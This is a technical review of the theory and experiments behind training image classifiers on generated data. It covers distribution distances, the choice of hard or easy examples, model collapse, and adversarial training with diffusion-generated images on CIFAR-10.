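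Generated images can look perfect even when their distribution does not overlap with that of real images. Suppose the corner pixel is black in every real photograph, and a generator reproduces the photographs exactly except that it brightens that pixel by 1/255 of the pixel range. No person could see the difference, but the two collections have no image in common, and a classifier that uses the corner pixel can be right on every generated image and wrong on every real one.

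This is why a small Wasserstein distance is not enough. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that images have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the corner-pixel example it is only 1/255, and an even smaller distance would not rule out the bad classifier.

Total variation distance has the opposite weakness. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and it reaches its maximum of 1 in the corner-pixel example, even though the pixel would not affect most sensible classifiers. Qi, Dai and Zhu (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data*, encountered this problem with data made up of curves, such as temperature records. Two Gaussian distributions of curves that differ by a tiny change of scale have a total variation distance of 1, so a bound based on it is useless there. They used Wasserstein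 distance instead, for estimators that satisfy a stability condition.

### Limiting how abruptly a model can change

The bad classifier has to switch its answer over a very short distance. A Lipschitz condition forbids this by capping how much a function can change per unit of distance. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for image $x$, positive for one label and negative for the other, and let $L_f$ be the cap on its rate of change. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true log-odds of the labels, with cap $L^*$. Around each generated image that the model labels as well as possible, draw a ball of radius

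$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\;\frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

Neither function can reach zero inside the ball, so the model still gives the best label there. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that the excess error in the target is at most the probability that a real image lies outside all the balls.

For example, if the score is 2 with a cap of 4, and the true log-odds are 3 with a cap of 10, the radius is the smaller of 2/4 and 3/10, which is 0.3. A score that drops from 2 to −2 when one pixel changes by 1/255 needs a cap of at least 1,020, so a cap of 4 excludes the corner-pixel classifier. The cap doesn't solve the problem of the missing night scenes, because a street at night differs from the same street at noon in nearly every pixel, and a ball of radius 0.3 around the noon picture doesn't contain the night one.

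For ordinary networks the guarantee is probably weak even for invisible differences. If an attacker can flip the label of a generated image with a change of size $\delta$, the ball around that image has a radius of at most $\delta$, and attacks on ordinary networks succeed with changes too small to see. Developers can enforce a lower cap during training, but a model that changes only slowly may be unable to fit the labels. A second bound shows the conflict:

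$$\text{excess error}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}+r_n+L\,W_1\,}.$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, $L$ combines the caps on the model and the labels, and $r_n$ shrinks as the number of generated images grows. The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, measures how far the best available model is from the true label probabilities. Tightening the cap on the model reduces $L\,W_1$ but increases $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$.

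### The worst case and the usual case

Odunlami and colleagues tested which case applies to current generators by recreating eight ImageNet categories, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each of the 10,400 photographs. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated an image for every caption, while HunyuanImage 3.0, which needs much more computing time, generated 1,000, for a total of 32,200. A discriminator distinguished the generated images from the photographs with almost perfect accuracy. Exactly perfect accuracy would mean that the real and generated distributions do not overlap.

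They then deliberately trained a bad classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with swapped labels. In the most extreme result, its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. If the generators had covered the real distribution, the correct and swapped labels would have conflicted more and more as the training set grew, and no classifier could have fitted both. The experiment therefore supports the view that real and generated images hardly overlap. It also shows how misleading a generated test set can be in principle, since testing only on generated images would miss the 99.25% error on real ones.

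Ordinary training would almost certainly not produce such a classifier, as the paper notes. The paper also reports results for 90 networks from 14 families, including convolutional networks and transformers, trained only on correctly labelled generated images. Within each generator's data, networks with lower error on generated test images tended to have lower error on real ones too. The correlation was strong, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92 for Qwen-Image. Since the theory allows the two errors to be unrelated, something about how networks learn must connect them, but nobody has fully explained the connection.

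This result supports comparing models on generated images, but a high correlation does not mean that the two errors are equal. More importantly, every generated image in this experiment followed the caption of a real photograph, so the generated set contained roughly the same subjects and settings as the real one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a generator that produces no night scenes.

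Odunlami and colleagues tested something like that in a toy experiment. They moved the synthetic data step by step across the boundary between two classes, until one class had disappeared from the training set. The error jumped almost at once from the best possible level to that of random guessing. Near the jump, with the same kind of data, some training runs still did as well as possible while others did no better than chance.

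### Robustness that carries over

Adversarial training pushes a model's mistakes further away from its training images, which is roughly what the argument with the balls needs. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a transfer result for this case. They define the average robustness of a classifier as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, counting zero for an image that it already gets wrong. If each class is equally common in both distributions, then

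$$\big|\text{robustness on generated images}-\text{robustness on real images}\big|\;\le\;W_c,$$

where $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images of the same class, averaged over classes.

The inequality follows from pairing each real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. A real image's distance to its nearest mistake is at most its distance to its partner plus the partner's distance to its own nearest mistake, because going through the partner is one way to reach a mistake. Swapping the roles of the real and generated images gives the other half of the inequality. If the average robustness is 0.5 on generated images and $W_c$ is 0.2, it is between 0.3 and 0.7 on real ones.

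This inequality holds for every classifier and is consistent with the negative results above. The corner-pixel classifier is always within 1/255 of a mistake, so its robustness on generated images is tiny and the inequality guarantees nothing for real images. In effect, measuring robustness on generated images replaces the Lipschitz condition.

However, the guarantee concerns an average, which can be 0.5 even if the classifier is wrong on half of the images, provided the other half have a distance of 1. The guarantee is also vacuous whenever $W_c$ exceeds the robustness on generated images. The usual attacks on CIFAR-10 are so small that the bound is useful at their scale only if the generator is very close to the real distribution. This is hard to check because $W_c$ is hard to estimate from samples.

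Sehwag and colleagues therefore used a substitute, ARC. They trained discriminators to tell real from generated images while an attacker perturbed both, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell towards 50% as the attack grew stronger. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. A small ARC means slight changes are enough to make real and generated images indistinguishable. The theory only shows that $W_c$ is at least four times the ARC, so a small ARC does not prove that $W_c$ is small.

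ARC worked well in practice. The team took a million images from each of seven generators, trained a network adversarially on each set alone, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images under attack. The table shows four of the seven generators and includes FID, a common quality score that compares summary statistics of real and generated images. Lower is better for both ARC and FID.

| Training images | Robust accuracy on real images | FID | ARC |
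|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | 48.7% | – | – |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranked all seven generators in the right order, while FID ranked StyleGAN above DDPM and put WGAN-ALP last. Seven generators on one dataset is a small sample, but the pattern helps explain the near-perfect discriminators. Without an attacker, even a four-layer network could tell every generator's images from real ones almost perfectly, including those of DDPM, which were the most useful for training. Very small perturbations made DDPM's images almost impossible to tell from real ones. Separability is therefore weak evidence about whether one set of images can replace another, and the size of the difference matters more.

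The DDPM result also shows how generated images can train a more robust model than the real images the generator learned from. Sehwag and colleagues express robustness on real images as robustness on the training set minus two penalties, one for overfitting and one for the difference between the generated and real distributions. A million fresh images reduce the overfitting, but the second penalty stays the same however many images the generator makes. A million DDPM images still gave more robustness than the 50,000 real ones, while a million from any of the other six generators gave less.

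### How much generated data to mix in

Most developers have some real images (target data) and want to add generated ones (source data). Ben-David and colleagues studied a learner that minimises $\alpha$ times the error on target examples plus $1-\alpha$ times the error on source examples, and worked out which $\alpha$ gives the best guarantee. Once there are more than $V/A^2$ labelled target examples, the guarantee is best when the learner ignores the source data, however much of it there is. Here $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a model class is, and $A$ is essentially $\tfrac12 d+\lambda$. For a linear classifier of product reviews with $V = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Halving $A$ would raise it to about 12,500. Neural networks have a far larger $V$, so the formula gives no usable count for them, but enough real data can still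 bring their error below the lowest level that data from a different distribution can reach.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, looked for the best synthetic-to-real ratio. They found that standard bounds lead to an all-or-nothing answer, either no synthetic data or as much as possible, which does not fit what happens in practice. So they treated synthetic data as a regulariser, meaning an extra term in the loss that pulls the model towards a default solution. In their simplest case, a form of regression, the model $f$ minimises

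$$(1-w)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+w\,\|f-g\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of real examples and $g$ is the rule that the synthetic data follow. This corresponds to an unlimited supply of synthetic examples with total weight $w$. The synthetic-to-real ratio is $\rho = w/(1-w)$. When the functions involved are very smooth, their bound on the test error is roughly

$$\frac{D+\sigma^2}{N\rho^2}+\rho^2D,$$

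where $D$ measures how far $g$ is from the truth and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the real labels.

The first term is the variance, the error that comes from fitting accidents of a small real dataset, and a stronger pull towards $g$ reduces it. The second is the bias, which grows as the model copies the generator's mistakes. Their sum falls and then rises as $\rho$ increases, giving a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at

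$$\rho^*=\left(\frac{1+\sigma^2/D}{N}\right)^{1/4}.$$

With 16 times as many real examples, the best ratio is half as large, so the best number of synthetic examples is eight times as large. Noisier real data or a better generator raises the ratio. Shidani and colleagues also proved a more general bound, in which a Wasserstein distance term replaces the bias. It requires a Lipschitz condition on the models, as one would expect from the corner-pixel example. If the distance is zero, the best choice under this bound is to generate as much data as possible.

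In their main test, a network learned to mark lesions in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. It trained on 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, plus between 0.25 and 8 times as much generated data. More real data always lowered the validation loss. Generated data lowered it up to a ratio of about 2 and then raised it again. When the researchers left noise in the generated images by stopping the denoising early, the U-shaped loss curve became sharper and the best ratio fell, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, with 500 real images for the classifier, accuracy rose steadily with more real data, while the effect of generated images depended on their quality.

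The U-shape is better supported than the formula for its lowest point. For the brain scans, the formula gave a best ratio of 1.96, very close to the observed one. But when the images were rescaled to unit variance, a routine step that does not change what they show, it gave 0.12. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. A reliable formula would be valuable because testing eight mixtures took them about 222 GPU-hours. For now, they recommend a rule of thumb of one to two synthetic examples per real one.

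Neither test shows that generated images reduced the total number of real images needed. The brain-scan generator was trained on the remaining scans from the same source, part of a collection of more than 200,000, and the CIFAR-10 generator on 50,000 images not used for the classifier. Both experiments simulate a situation in which the perception model has little real data but the generator has plenty. This can happen, for example, when a hospital is allowed to share a generator but not its patients' scans.

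The best ratio also depends on how training weights the two kinds of data. In the regression formula, $\rho$ is a ratio of weights, which equals the ratio of example counts only if every example has the same weight. When Sehwag and colleagues combined real and generated images, they made every training batch half real and half generated, and gave the real half 40% of the weight in the loss, regardless of how many generated images they had. With a fixed weight, a larger generated set adds variety without reducing the weight of the real images. Choosing the generated images by their discriminator scores added only about half a percentage point of robust accuracy on average. For training on synthetic curves alone, Qi and colleagues proved that with stable estimators the penalty for the generator's errors does not grow with the number of curves.

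This changes if the real images come from outside the target environment. The bound of Shidani and colleagues then gains a term for the distance between the real training data and the target, multiplied by the weight of the real data. If the generator is closer to the target than the real images are, giving the generated images more weight helps. A developer with photographs from sunny California and a good generator of Norwegian winter roads would be in this position. In the brain-scan version, the real training scans came from one research contractor and the test scans from another. Scans from a generator trained on the second contractor's data improved the results considerably. When the researchers degraded the generator, adding more real scans from the first contractor worked better.

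## Theory: whether to train on hard or easy examples

A generator can produce far more images than developers want to train on, so they have to choose among them. For simple models, researchers have worked out when it is best to choose hard images, which the current model gets wrong or only just gets right, and when easy images are better.

### Why examples near the boundary are informative

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one label to another. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches from "no" to "yes" at an unknown threshold. If earlier examples place the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, a labelled example at 0.9 adds nothing, while one at 0.5 halves the range. Starting from the full interval, twenty random examples leave a range about 0.09 wide on average. Twenty examples that each fall in the middle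 of the remaining range leave one about a millionth wide. But if the examples have to be picked from a random pool, the pool would need to contain hundreds of thousands of examples to include a suitable twentieth one.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same effect in linear classifiers with many features. A briefly trained classifier ranks a pool of labelled examples by their distance from its decision boundary, and a new classifier then trains only on the nearest, or hardest, ones. If the new classifier trains on $n$ random examples instead, its error falls in proportion to $1/n$. If the fraction of the pool kept is fixed, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the $1/n$ rate. If the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

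Selecting examples this way reduces the number needed for training, but the pool has to grow much faster than the training set. The method is therefore poorly suited to photographs, which someone has to take and label, and better suited to generated images.

The exponential gain also requires an accurate ranking, because the examples nearest to a wrong boundary can be far from the right one. Two linear classifiers whose boundaries are 10° apart disagree on 10/180, or about 6%, of inputs. Sorscher and colleagues found that if the ranking classifier's boundary is 10° from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

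### Why hard examples fail when data are scarce

With a small pool, training on the hardest examples works worse than training on a random selection, and training on the easiest works better. A linear learner with far fewer examples than features roughly averages the examples, each multiplied by its label, like the template in Schmidt and colleagues' model. Each example's contribution to the right answer is its distance from the true boundary. For Gaussian inputs, this distance averages 2.06 in the easiest tenth, 0.80 overall and 0.06 in the hardest tenth. The noise in all other directions is the same at every difficulty, so a small set of hard examples is almost all noise.

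Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Earlier studies recommended hard examples without qualification, probably because they started from large datasets.

### When some labels are wrong

So far every label has been correct, but labels on generated data are less reliable. *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2026) adds label errors to the model. Inputs are again Gaussian, and the true label depends on which side of a flat boundary an input lies. The generator labels inputs using its own boundary, and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between that boundary and the true one. A selector, which decides which examples to keep, has a third boundary with its own alignment to the true one. The generator produces the right mix of inputs, so coverage is not an issue.

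The generator is wrong exactly when an input falls between its boundary and the true one, so its error is the angle divided by 180°:

$$\text{error}=\frac1\pi\arccos\rho.$$

For $\rho = 0.95$, the angle is about 18° and the error about 10%. The wrong labels cluster near the true boundary. The formulas of Dohmatob and colleagues imply that about 42% of labels are wrong in the hardest tenth of the data but only 0.3% in the easiest half.

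Their main theorem assumes unlimited data and compares all ways of keeping a given fraction:

- If the generator and the selector are both close to perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error.
- If the generator is imperfect but the selector is close to perfect, keeping the easiest examples does.

The published proof mixes up the two cases, but direct calculation agrees with both results. The theorem is about which examples to keep, and doesn't show that discarding any is a good idea. With perfect labels and unlimited data, training on every example gives zero error.

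Dohmatob and colleagues derived an exact formula for the learner's error when data is limited, and their simulations matched it to within 2% on average. The table shows errors calculated from this formula for inputs with 200 features and a selector that has exactly the right boundary.

| Training set | 100 examples, correct labels | 5,000 examples, correct labels | 5,000 examples, 10% wrong labels |
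|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 33.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Hardest tenth | 49.5% | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| Easiest tenth | 36.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Random tenth | 44.3% | 17.6% | 20.0% |

When data is plentiful and correctly labelled, training on 500 hard examples works better than training on all 5,000. This is partly due to the loss function. The learner fits a straight line to labels of $+1$ and $-1$ by least squares, and examples far from the boundary make the line shallow, so the point where it crosses zero is less certain. A learner with a different loss might gain much less from discarding data.

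Dohmatob and colleagues also simulated four regimes, with 100 or 5,000 examples and a perfect or imperfect generator, and compared hard subsets with random ones. Only plentiful data from a perfect generator favoured a small hard set. In the other three regimes, using everything was best. But they left easy subsets out of this comparison. In the last column of the table, the easiest tenth beats the full set, and by the same formula the easiest half would do better still, with an error of 5.1%. (Their stated settings are also impossible for the perfect generator. A selector can't match the truth exactly and still be 60° away from a generator that matches it too.)

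### The test on ImageNet

To test the theory on photographs, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a vision transformer on either 160,000 or 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images. They used this model to label images and rank them by difficulty, then trained a new model on either the hardest or the easiest of these, using the first model's labels. All models trained for the same number of steps. Easy examples worked better when the first model had trained on 160,000 images, but hard examples worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the latter case, the new model's error came close to that of a model trained on the true labels.

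The switch fits the theory, but either fewer examples or worse labels could have caused it, since the smaller dataset meant both. The same model was also both generator and selector. In the linear theory, such a selector classifies every label as correct, and the new model can at best reproduce the old one's boundary. Whether hard or easy examples reproduce that boundary better then depends only on the number of examples. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for Sorscher and colleagues' rule about data size than for the theorem about wrong labels.

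A generator can also be good on average but poor on the hardest cases. Dohmatob and colleagues point to published results on a mathematics contest, where a language model scored 56.7% when trained on 1,000 selected examples and 53.3% when trained on the pool of 59,000 they were selected from. On the hardest questions, however, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They suggest this is because the model that generated the solutions was strong on typical questions and weak on the hardest ones. The training sets differed in more than size, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation holds for perception models, it may be right to keep hard examples of daytime scenes, where labels are reliable, but easy examples of cyclists in the rain, where labels are less reliable.

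### Model collapse

When each new model trains on the output of an earlier one, errors can accumulate until performance falls badly, which researchers call model collapse. In the linear model, for example, a first classifier trained on 5,000 correctly labelled examples with 200 features has an error of 4.9%. If each later classifier trains on 5,000 fresh inputs labelled by its predecessor, every round turns the boundary by about another 9° in a new random direction, and the error reaches about 15% after ten rounds.

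If a selector with the true boundary keeps only the easiest half each time, the error stays at about 4.9%, because that half contains almost no wrong labels. Of course, anyone who had such a selector could use it as the classifier. The protection comes from a selector that stays fixed while the labels drift, and a less accurate one protects less. Dohmatob and colleagues proved a related result for regression. Wrong generator weights normally set a floor under the error, however much data there is, and under certain conditions selection lowers that floor. (Confusingly, the appendix with this result describes examples far from the boundary as the hard ones.)

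They also retrained an ImageNet model repeatedly on its own labels. Performance declined over the rounds when the model trained on all the examples, but held steady when it trained only on those that were both hard and valid. This seems to contradict the theorem that easy examples are better when labels are unreliable. The validity check probably explains the difference, because removing wrong labels removes the main drawback of hard examples. But the paper doesn't explain how validity was checked. If the check used ImageNet's own labels, the method depended on human labelling in every round.

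This test used real photographs throughout and recycled only the labels. A generator that also makes the images can gradually stop producing rare kinds of scene, and a selector then has no images of those scenes to keep.

### How hard to go, and when to update

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used a similar linear model, with correct labels, to justify their method of generating hard images during training. As selection became stricter, accuracy for a given number of training examples first rose and then fell. One cause of the fall is that strict selection leaves too little data. In the example with 5,000 correctly labelled examples and 200 features, the error is lowest, at 1.1%, when the learner keeps about the 400 hardest. If it keeps only 210, the error is 2.5%, because there are barely more examples than features.

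A deep network showed the same rise and fall even when the number of examples kept was constant. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a classifier on 130,000 generated images of ImageNet-100 classes, then added the 130,000 images with the most uncertain predictions from a larger generated pool. Accuracy rose as the pool grew, then fell. The largest pool held 2.4 million images, so they kept about one in 18. They suspect that the most extreme picks included harmful outliers. This seems likely, because an image with nothing recognisable in it also produces an uncertain prediction.

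The selector also goes out of date. As the learner trains on the selected examples, its boundary moves away from the selector's, and the examples that the selector picks may no longer be hard for the learner. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore argue for updating the selector during training. As evidence, they tracked images that the classifier got wrong when they were added to the training set. The classifier's error on those images had been lower earlier in training, before it had trained on them. Some of this difference is an artefact, because the error at selection is 100% by definition and any fluctuation makes it lower at other times.

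Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, offer a more general argument. They treat what a model has to learn as a list of patterns, where the $k$-th pattern's strength in the data is proportional to $k^{-b}$, with $b > 1$. The model learns strong patterns first, and after time $t$ it has learned roughly the first $t^{r/b}$ of them, where $r$ depends on the training method. A fixed selection rule that multiplies any example's weight by at most $C$ also multiplies any pattern's strength by at most $C$. Such a rule can speed up learning for a while, but it doesn't change the exponent $r/b$.

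An ideal rule would keep moving all the weight to patterns the model has not yet learned, which raises the number learned to about $t^r$. With $r = 1$ and $b = 2$, training 100 times as long yields 10 times as many patterns under a fixed rule and 100 times as many under the ideal one. Zhang and Du acknowledge that nobody can implement the ideal rule exactly, because it requires knowing at every moment what the model has learned. Real images also contain many patterns at once, so reweighting images can't isolate one pattern. Approximations can still help. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (Zhao et al., 2026) found that, in language-model training, updating the weights of examples during training beat fixed selection for the same amount of computation.

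### How far linear models apply to deep networks

Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two-class problems with Gaussian inputs and linear classifiers, and that it leaves out the effects of repeated passes over the same data. The switch between easy and hard examples has also appeared in deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so at least the direction of the prediction seems to carry over.

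The size of the gain carries over less well to ImageNet, where Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking images by difficulty. Several that had worked on small datasets did poorly, and even with the best, they could drop only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Dropping images by any of the rankings also made the classes more unequal in size, which hurt accuracy until they partly rebalanced the classes. ImageNet may be an unfavourable case, because its creators had already filtered out many uninformative pictures.

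The meaning of "hard" also differs. In the linear model with correct labels, a slightly better boundary would get any hard example right. *Trivial or impossible* (2022) found that all the models tested, whatever their design, failed on the same 14.3% of ImageNet images, while 48.2% were easy for all of them. A selector that keeps only the very hardest images may fill the training set with ones that current networks learn little from. The useful images are more likely to be among the remaining 37.5%, on which models differ.

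Pre-training makes it more practical to keep only a small, selected part of a dataset. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 after it had been pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning on a selected 10% of the CIFAR-10 images worked at least as well as using the full set. A network that learned the basics in pre-training probably needs fewer easy examples, even when the new dataset is small.

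## Experiments: adversarial training with generated images

Adversarial training avoids an out-of-date selection because it makes each hard example against the current model. It needs many images to perturb, and a generator can supply them.

### Inside the training loop

Adversarial training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

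The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most for an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer part picks parameters that keep even this worst loss low. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images, some real and some generated.
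2. Add a small random change to each image, within the limit $\varepsilon$.
3. Work out for every pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it one step of size $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back within the limit, so that no pixel ends up more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually until there have been ten steps.
6. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and start again with a new batch.

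Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$. A pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103 after the random change. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless changes in other pixels mean that a lower value would raise the loss.

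All this makes training slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary update takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and an adversarial one about as much as 27, of which 20 are for the ten attack steps.

### The TRADES loss

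Most experiments with generated images use TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues based on their split of the robust error into clean error and boundary error. In its usual form, TRADES minimises

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards giving the same answer after a perturbation. The second term doesn't involve the label at all. This may be one reason why generated images with unreliable labels do so little harm.

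The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between clean and robust error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs between 0 and 1 whose correct label flips every $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a flip. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. Training favours the first classifier when $\beta$ is small and the second when it is large.

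Accuracy and robustness conflict less on real images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4%. Raising it further to 8 lowered both.

### Testing with AutoAttack

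A network can look robust because the test attack was weak. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that two earlier defences, Defense-GAN and ME-Net, which relied on generative or other models of the data, later failed against attacks designed for them. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard.

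AutoAttack is somewhat stronger than PGD. One of Wang and colleagues' networks had a robust accuracy of 64.6% under 40 steps of PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack, sometimes combined with one other attack. They are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 unless another is given.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy on test images peaks early and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Ordinary training can usually continue indefinitely without such a decline. Researchers call the decline robust overfitting, and the usual remedy is to keep the version of the network that did best on a separate validation set.

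Wang and colleagues measured how generated images affect this pattern. Each run in the table lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 training images each.

| Generated images available | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

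Without generated images, the best network came after 91 epochs. With 500,000 or more, the overfitting disappeared.

The gains beyond a million images look small partly because the runs were short. A run of 400 epochs processes 20 million images, 70% of them generated, so it can use at most 14 million generated images, however many are available. Longer runs did better. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy was 63.8% after 400 epochs and 67.3% after 2,400.

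### Replacing photographs from the web

In 2020 the best network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a robust accuracy of 57.1%. The same network reached 65.9% with 500,000 additional web photographs that Carmon and colleagues had selected. The collection those photographs came from has since been withdrawn because it contained offensive images.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, tried to close the gap without outside photographs. They generated a million images with DDPM, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then trained two sizes of WideResNet, a common image network. Robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 60.7% for the medium network (36 million parameters) and from 57.2% to 63.6% for the large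 one (267 million).

When trained with the 500,000 web photographs instead, the two networks reached 63.1% and 65.9%. A million DDPM images therefore gave a bit under three-quarters of the benefit of half a million real ones. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, 100,000 of the same web photographs gave about half the benefit of all 500,000. If that holds here too, the million DDPM images helped as much as between 100,000 and 500,000 real photographs would.

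Part of the gain did not require a generator. Rebuffi and colleagues raised the medium network's robust accuracy to 57.5% by combining CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, with averaging the network's parameters over the course of training. Adding CutMix to the generated images did not change the medium network's robust accuracy but raised the large network's to 64.2%.

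Gowal and colleagues then generated 100 million DDPM images and trained for 2,000 epochs. The large network reached 66.1%, slightly above the result with web photographs. The generator had still learned from only 50,000 real images.

### Why copies of a small dataset help

Even a crude generator can improve robustness. For each class, Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which were coloured blurs. Training on batches of 80% real images and 20% blurs still raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

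Their explanation is that additional images have to be varied and must not simply repeat the training set. To check this, they took 10,000 images from each source and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. They compared images by the features that a standard network extracts, which is only a rough measure of similarity. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would fall in each group. For mixup, which blends pairs of training images, 90% of the neighbours were training images. DDPM came closest to the ideal, with 29% training images, 29% test images and 42% other DDPM images.

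DDPM also gave the most robust networks of the generators compared. StyleGAN2 images had a better FID score (2.57 against 3.15) but gave a robust accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 60.7% for DDPM. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar result when they compared generators.

The generated images don't need very accurate labels. An ordinary classifier with about 96% accuracy, trained on the same 50,000 images, labelled them. When Gowal and colleagues replaced it with one that was only 74% accurate, the medium network still reached 58.2%, compared with 54.4% without generated images.

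Coverage matters more, at least for large networks. In an experiment that controlled coverage exactly, images from another generator, BigGAN, stood in for real data. The training set was 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images, which came from between zero and ten of the classes. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images rose as more classes were included. Large networks gained the most, and with all ten classes present the largest beat the smallest by 17 points. A large enough network can apparently become robust despite many bad images if a few good ones cover every class.

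### Better generators

By 2023 diffusion models had improved, and Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with the newer EDM. For CIFAR-10, EDM was also trained only on the 50,000 training images. They kept almost everything else the same, but EDM generates images of a requested class, so no classifier has to label them. The table shows results for the large WideResNet.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
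|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 57.2% | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 1 million from DDPM | 86.9% | 63.6% | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 500,000 from the web | 90.5% | 65.9% | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 100 million from DDPM | 88.7% | 66.1% | Gowal and colleagues |
| 50 million from EDM | 93.3% | 70.7% | Wang and colleagues |

The last two rows come from much longer training runs than the others, so they overstate the advantage of generated images over web photographs. In a fairer comparison, the medium network trained for 800 epochs with the same batch size and reached 64.0% with a million EDM images and 63.1% with the 500,000 web photographs. By this measure, a million EDM images are at least as useful as half a million real ones.

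Higher-quality EDM images clearly improved robust accuracy. Images made in five denoising steps had an FID of 35.5 and led to a robust accuracy of 57.8%. With ten steps, the FID fell to 2.5 and robust accuracy rose to 62.8%. With twenty, the FID was 1.8 and robust accuracy was 63.4%, and more steps brought no further gain. So FID seems to be a reasonable guide when one generator makes all the images, even though it ranked StyleGAN2 and DDPM in the wrong order.

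Only the adversarial perturbations made these images hard. For their sets of a million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest, presumably the easy ones. This selection fits the theory that easy examples are safer when labels may be wrong.

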